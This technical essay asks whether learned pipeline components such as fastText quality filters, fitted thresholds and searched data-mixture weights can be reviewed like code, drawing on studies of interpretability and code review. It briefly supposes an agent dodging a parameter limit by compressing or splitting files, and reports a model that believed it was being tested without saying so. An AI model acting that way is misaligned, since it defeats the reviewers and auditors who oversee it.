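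The origin field can also show that values were fitted under different conditions from those in which the pipeline uses them. Ettinger and colleagues fitted the topic shares for web text on an older dataset, DCLM-Baseline, because their own was not ready, and expected the preferences to carry over. Their difficulty filter removed problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved in at least six of eight attempts. To save time and computing power, they started from the same filtered set when training the 32-billion-parameter model, which might have solved different problems that reliably.

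Even in a fully open pipeline, the origins of some components remain unknown. Anyone can download Olmo 3's topic classifier, but OpenAI has not published the training data of the two models that labelled many of its examples. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) applies a stricter standard to a related model, DR Tulu. It does not classify DR Tulu as fully open because the developers, although they published the pipeline that trained it to search, started from a model whose data and recipes are not fully available.

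### How a reviewer can find them

A reviewer can begin by searching the code for commands that load or query a model, for web addresses and for access keys. The reviewer can also look for comparisons between a score and a threshold, then trace what computed the score. Long tables of numbers with no explanation and no script to regenerate them are also worth investigating. Zhou's proposed scan of Debian's archive would have looked for such tables automatically.

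The next check is to build and run each step on a clean machine without a network connection. A step that downloads lid.176 or queries GPT-4.1 will fail, and the error usually shows what was missing. Lingua will pass because its statistics come with the package, so the reviewer also needs to look for large data files inside installed packages. Blocking the internet would not expose Olmo 3's chat judge either, since Ettinger and colleagues hosted Qwen3 32B themselves. The reviewer can catch such cases by logging every file a program opens and every connection it makes, including connections to machines on the same network.

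None of these checks can detect a label or passage that a model wrote earlier, because "politics" is the same word whether a person or GPT-4.1 chose it. The reviewer has to consult the dataset's documentation or ask the people who made the dataset. If neither settles the question, the origin field should read "unknown", so that nobody mistakes a blank for proof that a person did the work.

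## Parameter count as a test, tried on fastText filters

Of the five candidate criteria, size is the easiest to apply. A team picks a limit, counts the stored numbers in each component, and treats everything under the limit as code. A script can do the counting, and anyone who runs it will get the same answer. The criterion also suits a definition of "reviewable" that includes a time limit. At one number a second, a reviewer could read 1,000 numbers in 17 minutes, but would need 19 years without a break to read 600 million. Segerie and Gédéon allowed tiny networks for a similar reason.

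FastText filters are a fair test case for the criterion because many pipelines use them and their arithmetic is simple enough that a reader can work out exactly what the stored numbers do.

### How fastText scores a document

Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, presented fastText as a quick alternative to neural networks with many layers. On an ordinary multicore processor it could train on more than a billion words in under ten minutes, and a tool that fast is practical for billions of web pages. It processes a document as follows:

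1. It splits the text at spaces and line breaks, and adds a marker at the end of the line that counts as a word. Each word from the training examples has its own row in a table. Capitals and punctuation matter, so "ice" and "ice," have separate rows.
2. If the user has switched on word pairs, it also treats every two neighbouring words as a unit, so that "not good" can count differently from "good". There are too many possible pairs to give each one a row. Instead, a formula called a hash function turns each pair into a number that picks one of a fixed set of slots.
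3. It looks up a vector, meaning a list of numbers, for each word and for each slot that a pair picked. These words and pairs are the document's features. It then averages their vectors.
4. It multiplies the average by a class vector for each label, number by number, and adds up the products. This is the linear layer. It gives one score per label, which fastText converts into probabilities that add up to 1.

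The pipeline then applies its threshold to the probability of the "good" label.

Training sets both the feature vectors and the class vectors. For each example, fastText calculates the probabilities and adjusts the vectors slightly to make the correct label more probable. fastText's *List of options* gives the defaults as five passes through the examples, 2,000,000 slots and 100 numbers per vector. Word pairs are off unless the user turns them on.

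### The DataComp-LM filter

*DataComp-LM* (Li et al., 2024) trained its filter on 400,000 examples, half of them positive. The positive examples came from the OpenHermes and Reddit texts, with each Reddit post joined to its highest-rated answer. The negative examples were web pages from an earlier version of the paper's own collection, whose text a different program had extracted. The paper left most of fastText's settings at their defaults but turned on word pairs, and it kept the highest-scoring 10% of documents.

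To choose this recipe, they filtered the same pool in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on each result. They then compared the models' CORE scores, which average performance over 22 tasks and are about zero for guessing.

| Recipe | CORE score |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Reddit as positive examples, word pairs, top 10% kept | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia as positive examples instead | 35.7 |
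| Top 15% kept instead | 39.8 |
| Top 20% kept instead | 38.7 |
| Single words only | 40.0 |

The word-pair setting adds two million vectors, or 200 million numbers, yet it made the smallest difference in the table. Even that difference is uncertain, because the version without pairs scored slightly higher on a broader set of tasks, 22.1 against 21.4. Moving the threshold from 10% to 20% changes a single number outside the trained file and lowered the score by 2.3 points. Changing the positive examples lowered it by 5.3 points, and a reviewer who only counted parameters would have had no reason to look at those examples.

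Filters of this kind, such as Olmo 3's quality filter, are still common. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) scores each web page with ten fastText classifiers, including DataComp-LM's. NVIDIA's documentation page *stages.text.filters.fasttext_filter* lists a ready-made fastText quality filter whose default label has the same name as the "good" label in DataComp-LM's file. The AI company Reflection tried DataComp-LM's filter for its Beam model but preferred its own newer classifier, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

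Other developers have kept the method and changed the examples. IBM Research (2025) also used 400,000 documents to train a filter for its GneissWeb project, but 190,000 of the 200,000 positive examples were synthetic. *Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used about the same number of documents, chosen with the help of six Llama models. The positive examples were documents that the stronger models predicted better than the weaker ones did. The three filters select for different qualities in a text, although each is a fastText file trained on about 400,000 documents.

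### One score for each feature

DataComp-LM's trained fastText filter is on Hugging Face as mlfoundations' *fasttext-oh-eli5* and takes up 2.39 GB. If each number takes four bytes, the file holds just under 600 million numbers, or nearly six million 100-number vectors. The slots for word pairs account for two million of these vectors, and most of the rest represent single words.

By this count, the filter is larger than Qwen2.5-0.5B-Base, the language model behind the 13-line program from *AutoData*. A team that set the limit at 550 million parameters would label the language model "code" and the word-averaging filter "opaque". Those labels are the wrong way round, and a little algebra shows why the filter's count is misleading.

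Suppose that a document has N features with the vectors a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ. Let b₁ be the class vector for "good" and b₀ the one for "ordinary". The score for each label is its class vector multiplied by the average of the feature vectors, so the difference D between the two scores is:

D = (b₁ − b₀) · (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / N

Multiplying a sum gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding. The multiplication can therefore happen once for each feature, before any document arrives:

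sᵢ = (b₁ − b₀) · aᵢ

D = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / N

Each sᵢ is a single number, so the filter averages one score per feature. The probability of "good" is 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), which rises with D, so a threshold on the probability is also a threshold on D. For example, keeping documents with a probability above 0.9 means keeping those with D above about 2.2.

A toy filter with two numbers per vector shows the two calculations side by side. Let b₁ be (2, 1) and b₀ be (0, 2), so that b₁ − b₀ is (2, −1). With word pairs switched off, the document "why ice floats" has four features:

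| Feature | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| why | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5 |
| ice | (0.2, 0.4) | 2 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0 |
| floats | (0.5, 0.2) | 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| end-of-line marker | (−0.1, 0.3) | 2 × (−0.1) − 0.3 = −0.5 |

The scores add up to 2.8, and dividing by four gives 0.7. The full calculation gives an average vector of (0.525, 0.35) and label scores of 1.4 and 0.7, which also differ by 0.7. With either method, the probability of "good" is about 0.67.

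*Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (Zolotov and Kung, 2017) proves that any classifier of this type has an equivalent that needs, for each word, only one fewer number than there are classes. A two-class filter therefore needs one number per word. The paper's analysis leaves out word pairs, but the same steps work for them because a slot's vector enters the average exactly as a word's does.

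The reduction shrinks DataComp-LM's file from nearly 600 million numbers to nearly six million. Apart from rounding, the short version makes the same decision on every document, yet a team with a limit of 100 million parameters would classify the published file as a learned artifact and the short version as code. The parameter count therefore depends on how someone stored the filter as well as on what the filter does.

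### Smaller files that are harder to read

Other ways of shrinking a fastText file make it harder to review. fastText's *FAQ* recommends 20,000 slots for a smaller model, but more word pairs then have to share a slot than with the default two million. The filters for mathematics and web code in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) use one million slots for sequences of up to four words. A 1,000-word document produces about 1,000 pairs, but about 3,000 sequences of two to four words, so in these filters a lower parameter count goes with more phrases sharing each slot.

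Compression can go much further. In *FastText.zip*, Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016) shrank eight text classifiers from between 65 and 122 megabytes to 64 kilobytes each, and accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points on average. At 16 kilobytes the average loss was 3.5 points. They discarded most of the features, replaced the remaining vectors with short codes, and stored only the positions that the hash function assigned to the words instead of the words themselves. A reviewer could scroll through a 16-kilobyte file in minutes but wouldn't find a list of the words it scores, which the original file included.

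Two very different kinds of model can also make nearly the same decisions. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish language model, trained a fastText model on about 480,000 keep-or-discard decisions from a good but slow quality filter. That filter was built on BERT, a neural network that reads words in context. The two agreed 94.4% of the time on a batch of text that the BERT filter had never processed.

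### What a list of scores leaves out

The short version does help a reviewer, who can sort the features by score and read the top and bottom of the list. Joulin and colleagues similarly ranked the words in a classifier that predicts the star ratings of Amazon reviews, using the length of each word's vector. The top ten include expected words such as "mediocre", "disappointing" and "worthless", but also "drm", the abbreviation for copy protection on digital goods. A reader can guess that customers complained about copy protection, but would have to check the reviews to confirm it.

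A reviewer can even repair a filter this way. Shum and colleagues found that the end-of-line marker was skewing their filter's scores according to document length, so they set its weight to zero by hand. When a pipeline puts each document on one line, the marker occurs once per document, and the formula divides its score by N. A marker with a score of 3 would add 0.75 to D in a document with four features but only 0.0015 in one with 2,000.

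The pairs are harder to interpret because they share slots. If the training examples contained 20 million different pairs, each slot would hold ten on average. Training fits one vector to all ten, so the slot's score combines pairs that may be unrelated, and the most frequent ones usually affect it most. The published file stores the words but not the pairs, so a reviewer who finds a slot with a strongly negative score can't tell which pair caused it. To find the candidates, the reviewer would have to hash every pair in the training examples.

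This gets worse with new text. Facebook's source code for fastText shows that a word missing from the training examples has no row and, under the default settings, adds nothing to the average by itself. But the program still hashes the pairs that the word forms with its neighbours into slots whose scores came from other phrases. On a page made up largely of unfamiliar words, most of the score would come from those unrelated phrases.

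Even without shared slots, there are too many scores to read one at a time, and most are too small to mean much individually. With pairs switched on, a 1,000-word document has 2,001 features, so each adds about a two-thousandth of its score to D. Suppose 300 of them are terms from one specialist subject, each with a score of −1. No single term would stand out to a reviewer, but together they would lower D by 0.15, enough to drop any document just above the threshold.

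A reviewer also can't read only the strongest scores and ignore the rest, because the weak scores decide the outcome for documents that contain no strong features. When Joulin and colleagues kept only the features with the longest vectors, some documents contained none of them, and accuracy could drop sharply. They had to add weaker features until every training document contained at least one of the kept features.

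Some effects of a filter appear only when it runs on a large collection. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a suite of French-English models, mixed benchmark test questions into a large body of web text and checked where four quality classifiers ranked them. It argues that DataComp-LM's filter would raise the share of leaked test questions in the training data. The likely reason is that the filter's positive examples include instructions with answers, which look a lot like test questions. The experiment measured rankings, not the effect on a trained model, but it found a side effect that no entry in a list of word scores would have revealed.

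The trained file doesn't contain the threshold. The description mlfoundations published with the filter specifies a percentile-based threshold, so whether a document is kept depends on the other documents in the pool. In a pool of 1,000 documents, a filter that keeps the top 10% keeps 100. If someone adds 500 spam documents that score lower than all the originals, the filter keeps 150, including 50 it previously dropped, even though the code and the trained file haven't changed.

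For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ranked documents separately within each topic and divided each topic into 20 tiers by score. A score that puts a politics page in the top tier might put a science page several tiers lower. To predict how the pipeline will treat a page, a reviewer needs the page's topic, the scores of every other page on that topic, and the six million feature scores.

### Few numbers and many

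A tiny component can also fail half of the definition of "reviewable". Reflection found many of its web filters by searching through rules with one or two conditions, each a limit on a measured property of a page. A judge model had scored a sample of documents from 0 to 4. The search ranked rules by efficiency, the rise in the average score divided by the share of text removed. A rule that removed 20% of the text and raised the average from 1.5 to 1.7 would have an efficiency of 0.2 / 0.2, or 1. Reflection then inspected the documents that the leading rules would remove and keep, and sometimes adjusted a limit before accepting it.

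Each rule has only one or two numbers, and anyone can predict what it will do to a page. But a limit found this way depends largely on the judge's preferences, and a reviewer who sees only the number can't tell. In the English part of the collection, the rules removed 68% of the text that remained after deduplication, or about 32 trillion tokens.

The number need not be fitted. fastText's hash function multiplies by 116049371 to combine two words into a pair, and the source code contains no explanation for that value. Changing it would send almost every pair to a different slot and ruin every filter already trained with pairs.

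A long blocklist of web addresses, like the one in Olmo 3's pipeline, fails the size test but is easy to review. If people had compiled a list of a million addresses by hand, a reviewer could predict the result for any page by looking up its address. If an agent added 20 lines, the reviewer could check just those 20, because each line affects only its own address. Retraining a fastText filter on 20 more examples, however, may change millions of numbers, and none of the changes means much alone.

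The number of stored values that combine in one decision is a better guide to how hard a component is to review than the total number stored. The blocklist uses one value per decision, however long the list is. The fastText filter combines 2,001 feature scores for a 1,000-word document, and the half-billion-parameter Qwen model uses nearly every value in its file. This measure ranks the three sensibly, which the total did not. It is still only a guide, because a single fitted threshold also counts as one value.

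We therefore can't use parameter count to decide whether a component is code. A parameter limit would also be easy to get around, because an agent could compress a file, reduce its number of slots or split it into smaller files without making any of it clearer.

Parameter count remains a useful warning sign, because within one project a larger file is often harder to read. littlelearner-ll's *LittleCurriculum Filter*, which selects text for young schoolchildren, includes a plain table of word scores (1.9 MB), a fastText classifier (57 MB) and a transformer, a neural network that reads words in context (299 MB). Each is harder to read than the one before it. The pattern doesn't hold between projects, since DataComp-LM's fastText file is eight times as large as that transformer.

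A team can record the parameter count of every component and check where the values came from when the count is high, or when it jumps in a change described as a code edit. A low count should not exempt a component from this check.

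## Whether a reviewer can follow the decision rule

A blocklist of a million web addresses is easy to review because its decision rule is easy to follow. A team might therefore ignore size and ask whether a reviewer can follow how a component gets from an input to an output. Developers often call such a component "inspectable", but the word can mean three things: that a reviewer can compute an output by hand, predict the output for new inputs, or say what the rule does to the final dataset or model.

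A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Olmo 3's pipeline removes exact copies of web pages by turning the text of each page into a short code, called a hash, and comparing the codes. Hardly anyone could compute a hash for a full page by hand, but anyone can predict that only one of two identical pages will stay. A patient person with a calculator and a fastText filter's list of scores could work out the result for any document, but would learn little about the result for the next one. In both cases, a reviewer can't tell from the rule alone how much of the collection will be removed, or whether a model trained on the rest will be better.

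### Stepping through a model by hand

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model "simulatable" if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through by hand every calculation that leads to the output. Whether a model qualifies could depend on the size of the whole model or only on the work needed for one input. These can differ greatly in a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree 20 questions deep can have more than a million endpoints, but each input needs at most 20 answers.

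Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective and concludes that no type of model is inherently readable. A long list of rules, or a linear model with thousands of inputs, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The definition is still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares supposedly readable models, limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

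Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, measured how well people can follow a model's decision rule. They recruited 1,000 people online to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, all trained on invented data with two to five inputs. For the regression and the network, a worksheet listed every multiplication and addition, with blanks for the results. Participants then had to give the model's answer after one input changed slightly, without blanks for redoing the sums. Guessing would be right half the time on either task. The results cover the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried.

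| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

For the neural network, the 54% on the changed input is statistically no better than guessing. The logistic regression is the closest to a fastText filter, which ends with the same calculation. More than a third of participants got the logistic regression wrong, even with a worksheet and at most five inputs.

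Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model needed for each input, such as looking up a value, comparing two numbers or adding them. People took longer as the count rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only for decision trees, perhaps because the counts for the other two models varied less. Participants consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which suggests people struggle beyond about 100 operations. The cause might also be the type of model, since no tree or regression in the study was that large.

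Even the short version of DataComp-LM's filter needs about 4,000 operations for a 1,000-word document (2,001 look-ups, 2,000 additions and a division), which is 40 times the number at which the participants were failing. But the participants were not engineers, and an engineer would leave the arithmetic to a computer. Since a computer can run any component, working one out by hand is a poor test of whether a person can review it. The task with the changed input is closer to a reviewer's job, which is to know how a component will treat documents it hasn't yet been run on.

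### Transparent models and missed mistakes

People can be good at predicting a model's output and still fail to notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. In the first, the model used either two facts about each apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and participants either saw its formula or saw only its predictions. Both versions of the model predicted the same price for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

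People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, while those who saw the eight-fact formula were the worst, worse even than those who saw no formula. Seeing a short formula did not make people follow the model's good predictions more closely.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, as much as for 350 square feet of floor space, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices. The difference disappeared in a third experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who also saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers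 in the formula distracted people from the apartment.

The formula did help the researchers, who could see how much it added for each bathroom and invented the odd apartments to exploit that. So a readable rule seems more useful to someone looking for a fault than to someone working through one case after another. This is weak evidence about engineers, because the participants were members of the public using a single linear model. Still, it would take a reviewer little effort to write down which documents a filter should keep before looking at its scores.

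### Holding ordinary code to the same standard

It would be unfair to reject a trained file for failing a test that ordinary code also fails. In June 2025, a software company set out to double pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

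The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so more than 21% may have received a careful reading. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that this measure misses many defects and any damage to maintainability.

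Open-source AI projects show a similar trend. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined pull requests from 224 organisations. People still formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use, as they had in early 2024. But by June 2026 reviewers were writing fewer than half as many comments per 1,000 lines, and for changes with detected AI use the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review.

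A "code" label means that somebody could review a component, not that anybody has. The practical advantage of code is that a reviewer can check it in parts. In a length filter, for example, a reviewer can check the word-counting function on its own, and the function's name or a comment can state its purpose. Lipton calls this "decomposability", meaning that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.

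Learned values can seem easy for a reviewer to follow when they aren't. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or weak immunity. This is because people at high risk may be more likely to get vaccinated. Similarly, the score for "ice" in a fastText filter depends on which other words appeared with it in the training examples, so a reviewer can't treat the score as a judgment on the word itself.

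Bodkin and colleagues make a comparable distinction in their proposal for comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. The audits are designed to stop development when people don't understand their own work, so contributors must thoroughly understand the design and how the software behaves. But they don't have to explain a model's internals, including its trained parameters, beyond what the field in general understands.

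### A short rule that people misread

The rule behind filters like DataComp-LM's is simple to state: train a classifier to tell good examples from ordinary web text, then keep the documents with the highest scores. *The Data-Quality Illusion* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) shows that, contrary to what the rule suggests, the kept documents often don't resemble the good examples, even though such filters do improve benchmark results.

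Their argument starts from a classifier that is as accurate as possible and has seen equal numbers of good and ordinary documents. Its score for a document x is:

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_good(x) is the probability of finding x among the good examples, and p_web(x) is the probability of finding it in ordinary web text. Dividing the top and bottom by p_web(x) shows that the score depends only on the likelihood ratio, p_good(x)/p_web(x). A document can therefore score high because it is common among the good examples or because it is rare on the web.

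Suppose that 20% of the good examples are short factual answers and 2% are mathematical derivations, while on the web the shares are 10% and 0.1%. If the classifier can tell only the type of document, the results are:

| Type | Share of good examples | Share of web text | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 20% | 10% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Derivations | 2% | 0.1% | 20 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the filter keeps the derivations and drops the short answers, although short answers are ten times as common among the good examples.

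To see whether this happens in practice, Nait Saada and colleagues filtered RedPajama-V2, a large web collection, using several sets of good examples, including DataComp-LM's mix of OpenHermes and Reddit posts. Their classifier was a logistic regression on document embeddings. They trained 350-million-parameter language models on versions of the collection filtered with varying strictness. They measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school-level multiple-choice questions, and its loss on the good examples, which is lower when the model predicts their text better.

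Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter became stricter. If the filter worked by imitation, the loss on the good examples should have kept falling too. The loss kept falling only when the good examples were the ARC-Easy questions, while for the other sets it fell and then rose. For two of these sets, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

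The loss is informative because, for a model that captures its training text perfectly, it splits into two parts:

loss on good examples = H(good) + KL(good ‖ selected)

H(good) is the unpredictability of the good examples, which no filter can change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the selected text is from those examples. If the loss rises, the selected text must have moved further from them. A 350-million-parameter model is imperfect, so the experiments support this conclusion but don't prove it.

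Nait Saada and colleagues then sorted the KnowledgePile examples into ten groups by the classifier's score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. In effect, the filter was also discarding part of the good set. The top groups were closer in content to ARC-Easy, which helps explain why accuracy rose. Another selection method, which does try to match the good examples, produced a model that predicted OpenOrca better but did worse on the benchmark. The later conference version, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, adds that filtered web text can be better training data than the good examples when there are enough good examples to train on.

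The score may not measure quality even in a broader sense. For comparison, Nait Saada and colleagues made text of known quality by shuffling the tokens in a chosen share of the documents. When tested on a given mixture, models trained on cleaner mixtures mostly did better than models trained on that mixture itself. Bands of documents sorted by classifier score showed no such order. Training on a middle band could give better results on both the lowest and the highest band than training on those bands directly. One classifier also learned to score short documents higher, because its examples of good text were shorter than the web pages.

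Most of these results come from small models and a single benchmark, but the ratio argument applies to any accurate classifier, including one built with fastText. The misunderstanding arose because people misjudged a rule's effect on a large collection, not because a trained file hid something, and they can make the same mistake with a rule they wrote themselves. For example, a rule that drops every page with a curly bracket to remove broken web code would also remove a great many programming tutorials. Finding out what a rule does to a dataset or model takes an experiment whether the component is code or a learned artifact, so the ability to predict that effect can't be used to tell the two apart.

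### Interpretability tools as a way in

Trained files may not stay unreadable. Some interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside neural networks, are now optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons (a network's basic units) in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) finds the work well reasoned but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether it applies to those laboratories' unpublished architectures.

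Another approach translates a model's internal activity into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a list of internal numbers in words and another copy to rebuild the numbers from the description. The descriptions helped Anthropic's auditors find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers had to check the findings by other methods.

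The people who build these tools have become more modest about complete explanations, which have proved difficult. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team once aimed mainly to understand a network's mechanisms in full, but now gives priority to safety work that can bring benefits within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Translation into text is going better than complete explanation, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on it, but Lindsey reports that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

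A trained filter might not be reviewable even if every neuron had an accurate label. The reviewer would have something like the fastText filter's list of word scores, only longer, and still couldn't predict the close decisions from it. A translated description covers the model's activity on only one input, which is run transparency in Creel's terms, and a reviewer who relies on it is trusting two more learned artifacts. Writing the learned values out as a program wouldn't help either, because incomprehensible source code is "just another type of opaque model" (Juliano 2019, *Position Paper*).

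For now, interpretability tools are best used to test components that a team has already classified as opaque. They can uncover faults that ordinary behavioural testing would miss. If a tool let reviewers predict what a filter would do with new documents, the team would have good reason to reconsider that classification.

### Prediction as the test

Readability is useful for classifying a component only if the team tests whether a reviewer can predict what the component will do. For a text filter, the team could give a reviewer everything in the filter's inventory entry and 20 unseen documents, and ask which ones the filter will keep. The reviewer must answer before anyone runs it. Half the documents should be ones that the filter keeps. Otherwise, if the filter keeps 10% of documents, a reviewer could get 90% right by always answering "drop". Some documents should also be close to the filter's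 threshold, because anyone can predict that it will drop obvious spam.

Someone who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more of the 20 right. A reviewer who gets 15 has therefore probably understood something about the filter, but is still wrong about a quarter of the documents, which is too many to approve a change just by reading it. If the filter is a 50-word minimum with a clear definition of a word, the reviewer should get all 20 right. A long program needs a separate test for each part, since few people could predict the output of the whole.

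A reviewer who checks twenty documents would almost never find an exclusion that affects one document in 100,000, so the reviewer should also point to the line or value that decides each case. The reviewer can do this with a written rule, where even a rare exclusion has its own line, but usually not with a fastText filter.

The rule written in the 13-line program from *AutoData* is readable, but the component as a whole is not. A reviewer can work out which candidate document is most likely to win each place only with the stored scores from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Base.

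Even a reviewer who gets all 20 documents right may not know why the minimum is 50 words rather than 40, so the team has to ask for the reason separately.

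## Hyperparameters and data-mixture weights found by search

A person might have picked a length filter's 50-word minimum, or a program might have tried twenty values and kept the best one. Under the next criterion, a value counts as code if a person chose it and as learned if a fitting procedure set it from data. New York's Local Law 144 uses a similar test.

The criterion clearly classifies a fastText file as learned and a hand-compiled blocklist as code, but it is harder to apply to numbers that anyone can read but that a program found by search. One example is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves a model's parameters. Developers call it a hyperparameter because training does not adjust it the way it adjusts the parameters. Another example is a list of mixture weights for ten data sources.

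### Searching for a setting

The simplest method, grid search, tries every combination of a few values for each setting, so the number of runs multiplies with each added setting. The training script in Karpathy's autoresearch has 14 settings. Trying three values of each would take about 4.8 million runs, or 45 years on one machine at five minutes a run. Random search tries random combinations until the time runs out. More elaborate methods use earlier results to choose the next run. One of them, TPE, compares the values in its best runs with those in the rest and favours values that are more common among the best.

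Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tried nine methods on the autoresearch script. They gave each method 24 hours of training time and repeated the test with three random seeds. Karpathy's values scored about 0.991 bits per byte. Random search reached 0.9873 on average, TPE reached 0.9768, and a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that edited the code directly reached 0.9770. Results also varied with the seed. CMA-ES, another established method, reached 0.9741 with its best seed and only 0.9829 with its worst.

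Whichever method a team uses, the script ends up with a line that assigns a number to a name such as MATRIX_LR. A reviewer can't tell from that line whether Karpathy set the number by hand, TPE picked it, or an agent kept it after a lucky five-minute run.

### Searching for a mixture

Testing a data mixture at full size would mean training the full model, so developers usually train small proxy models on different mixtures. They then fit a formula to the results to predict which mixture would do best.

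Suppose a team has two sources, web text and computer code, and trains three small models:

| Share of code | Share of web text | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.06 |
| 30% | 70% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.02 |

If x is the share of code, exactly one parabola passes through the three results:

loss = 0.9975 + (x − 0.35)²

The loss is lowest at x = 0.35, so the team chooses 35% code and 65% web text, a mixture it has never tried. If the third run had ended at 1.03 instead of 1.02, the best share of code would have been about 33%.

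Now suppose that the final model needs 100 billion tokens, the team has only 6 billion tokens of code, and it will not repeat any text more than four times. Code can then fill at most 4 × 6 / 100, or 24%, of the training data. The predicted loss is still falling at 24%, so the team uses that share. With another 6 billion tokens of code, the limit would rise to 48% and the best share would again be 35%. The team can explain 24% by its supply of code but 35% only by the record of three runs, and a settings file doesn't show this difference.

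*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) did this with 17 sources from the Pile, a public text collection, and 512 proxy models. They fitted a set of decision trees, which could score a million mixtures in under ten seconds, and averaged the 100 mixtures with the best predictions. The method assumes that mixtures keep the same ranking as models grow. They tested this by training 64 models, each with a billion parameters, on new mixtures. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Their mixture averaged 47.3 on 14 benchmarks, against 45.1 for the shares the Pile's makers recommended.

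Liu and colleagues could not fully explain the shares they found. In a simpler version of their formula, adding philosophy papers appeared to help a model predict every other source. They describe such interactions as hard even for experts to understand.

An earlier method, DoReMi (2023), trains one proxy model and adjusts the data shares during training, giving more weight to the sources on which the proxy is furthest behind a reference model. Developers then use the resulting shares to train the large model. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) calls this approach "proxy optimization-based". RegMix matched or beat DoReMi with about a tenth of the computing power.

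Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, studied the choices inside RegMix and its successors while developing the mixing method for Olmo 3. The published methods used from 4 to 512 proxy models, and each paper reported a good fit, though they recommended different formulas. In the *Olmix* tests, proxy models with at least 15 million parameters ranked mixtures much as billion-parameter models did, with a correlation of about 0.89 or more. At one million parameters, the size that *RegMix* recommends, the correlation was 0.73. This disagreement with *RegMix* shrank when they read its public code and found that its "1M" model had closer to 15 million parameters. A team that relied on the published size could have searched with models too small to rank mixtures reliably.

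Chen and colleagues also limited repetition, as in the example above. When they loosened the limit, the share of web text about software development rose and the share about literature fell. They think literature had been a substitute for more useful text that was in short supply. A reviewer who saw only the final shares might have taken literature's share as a measure of its value.

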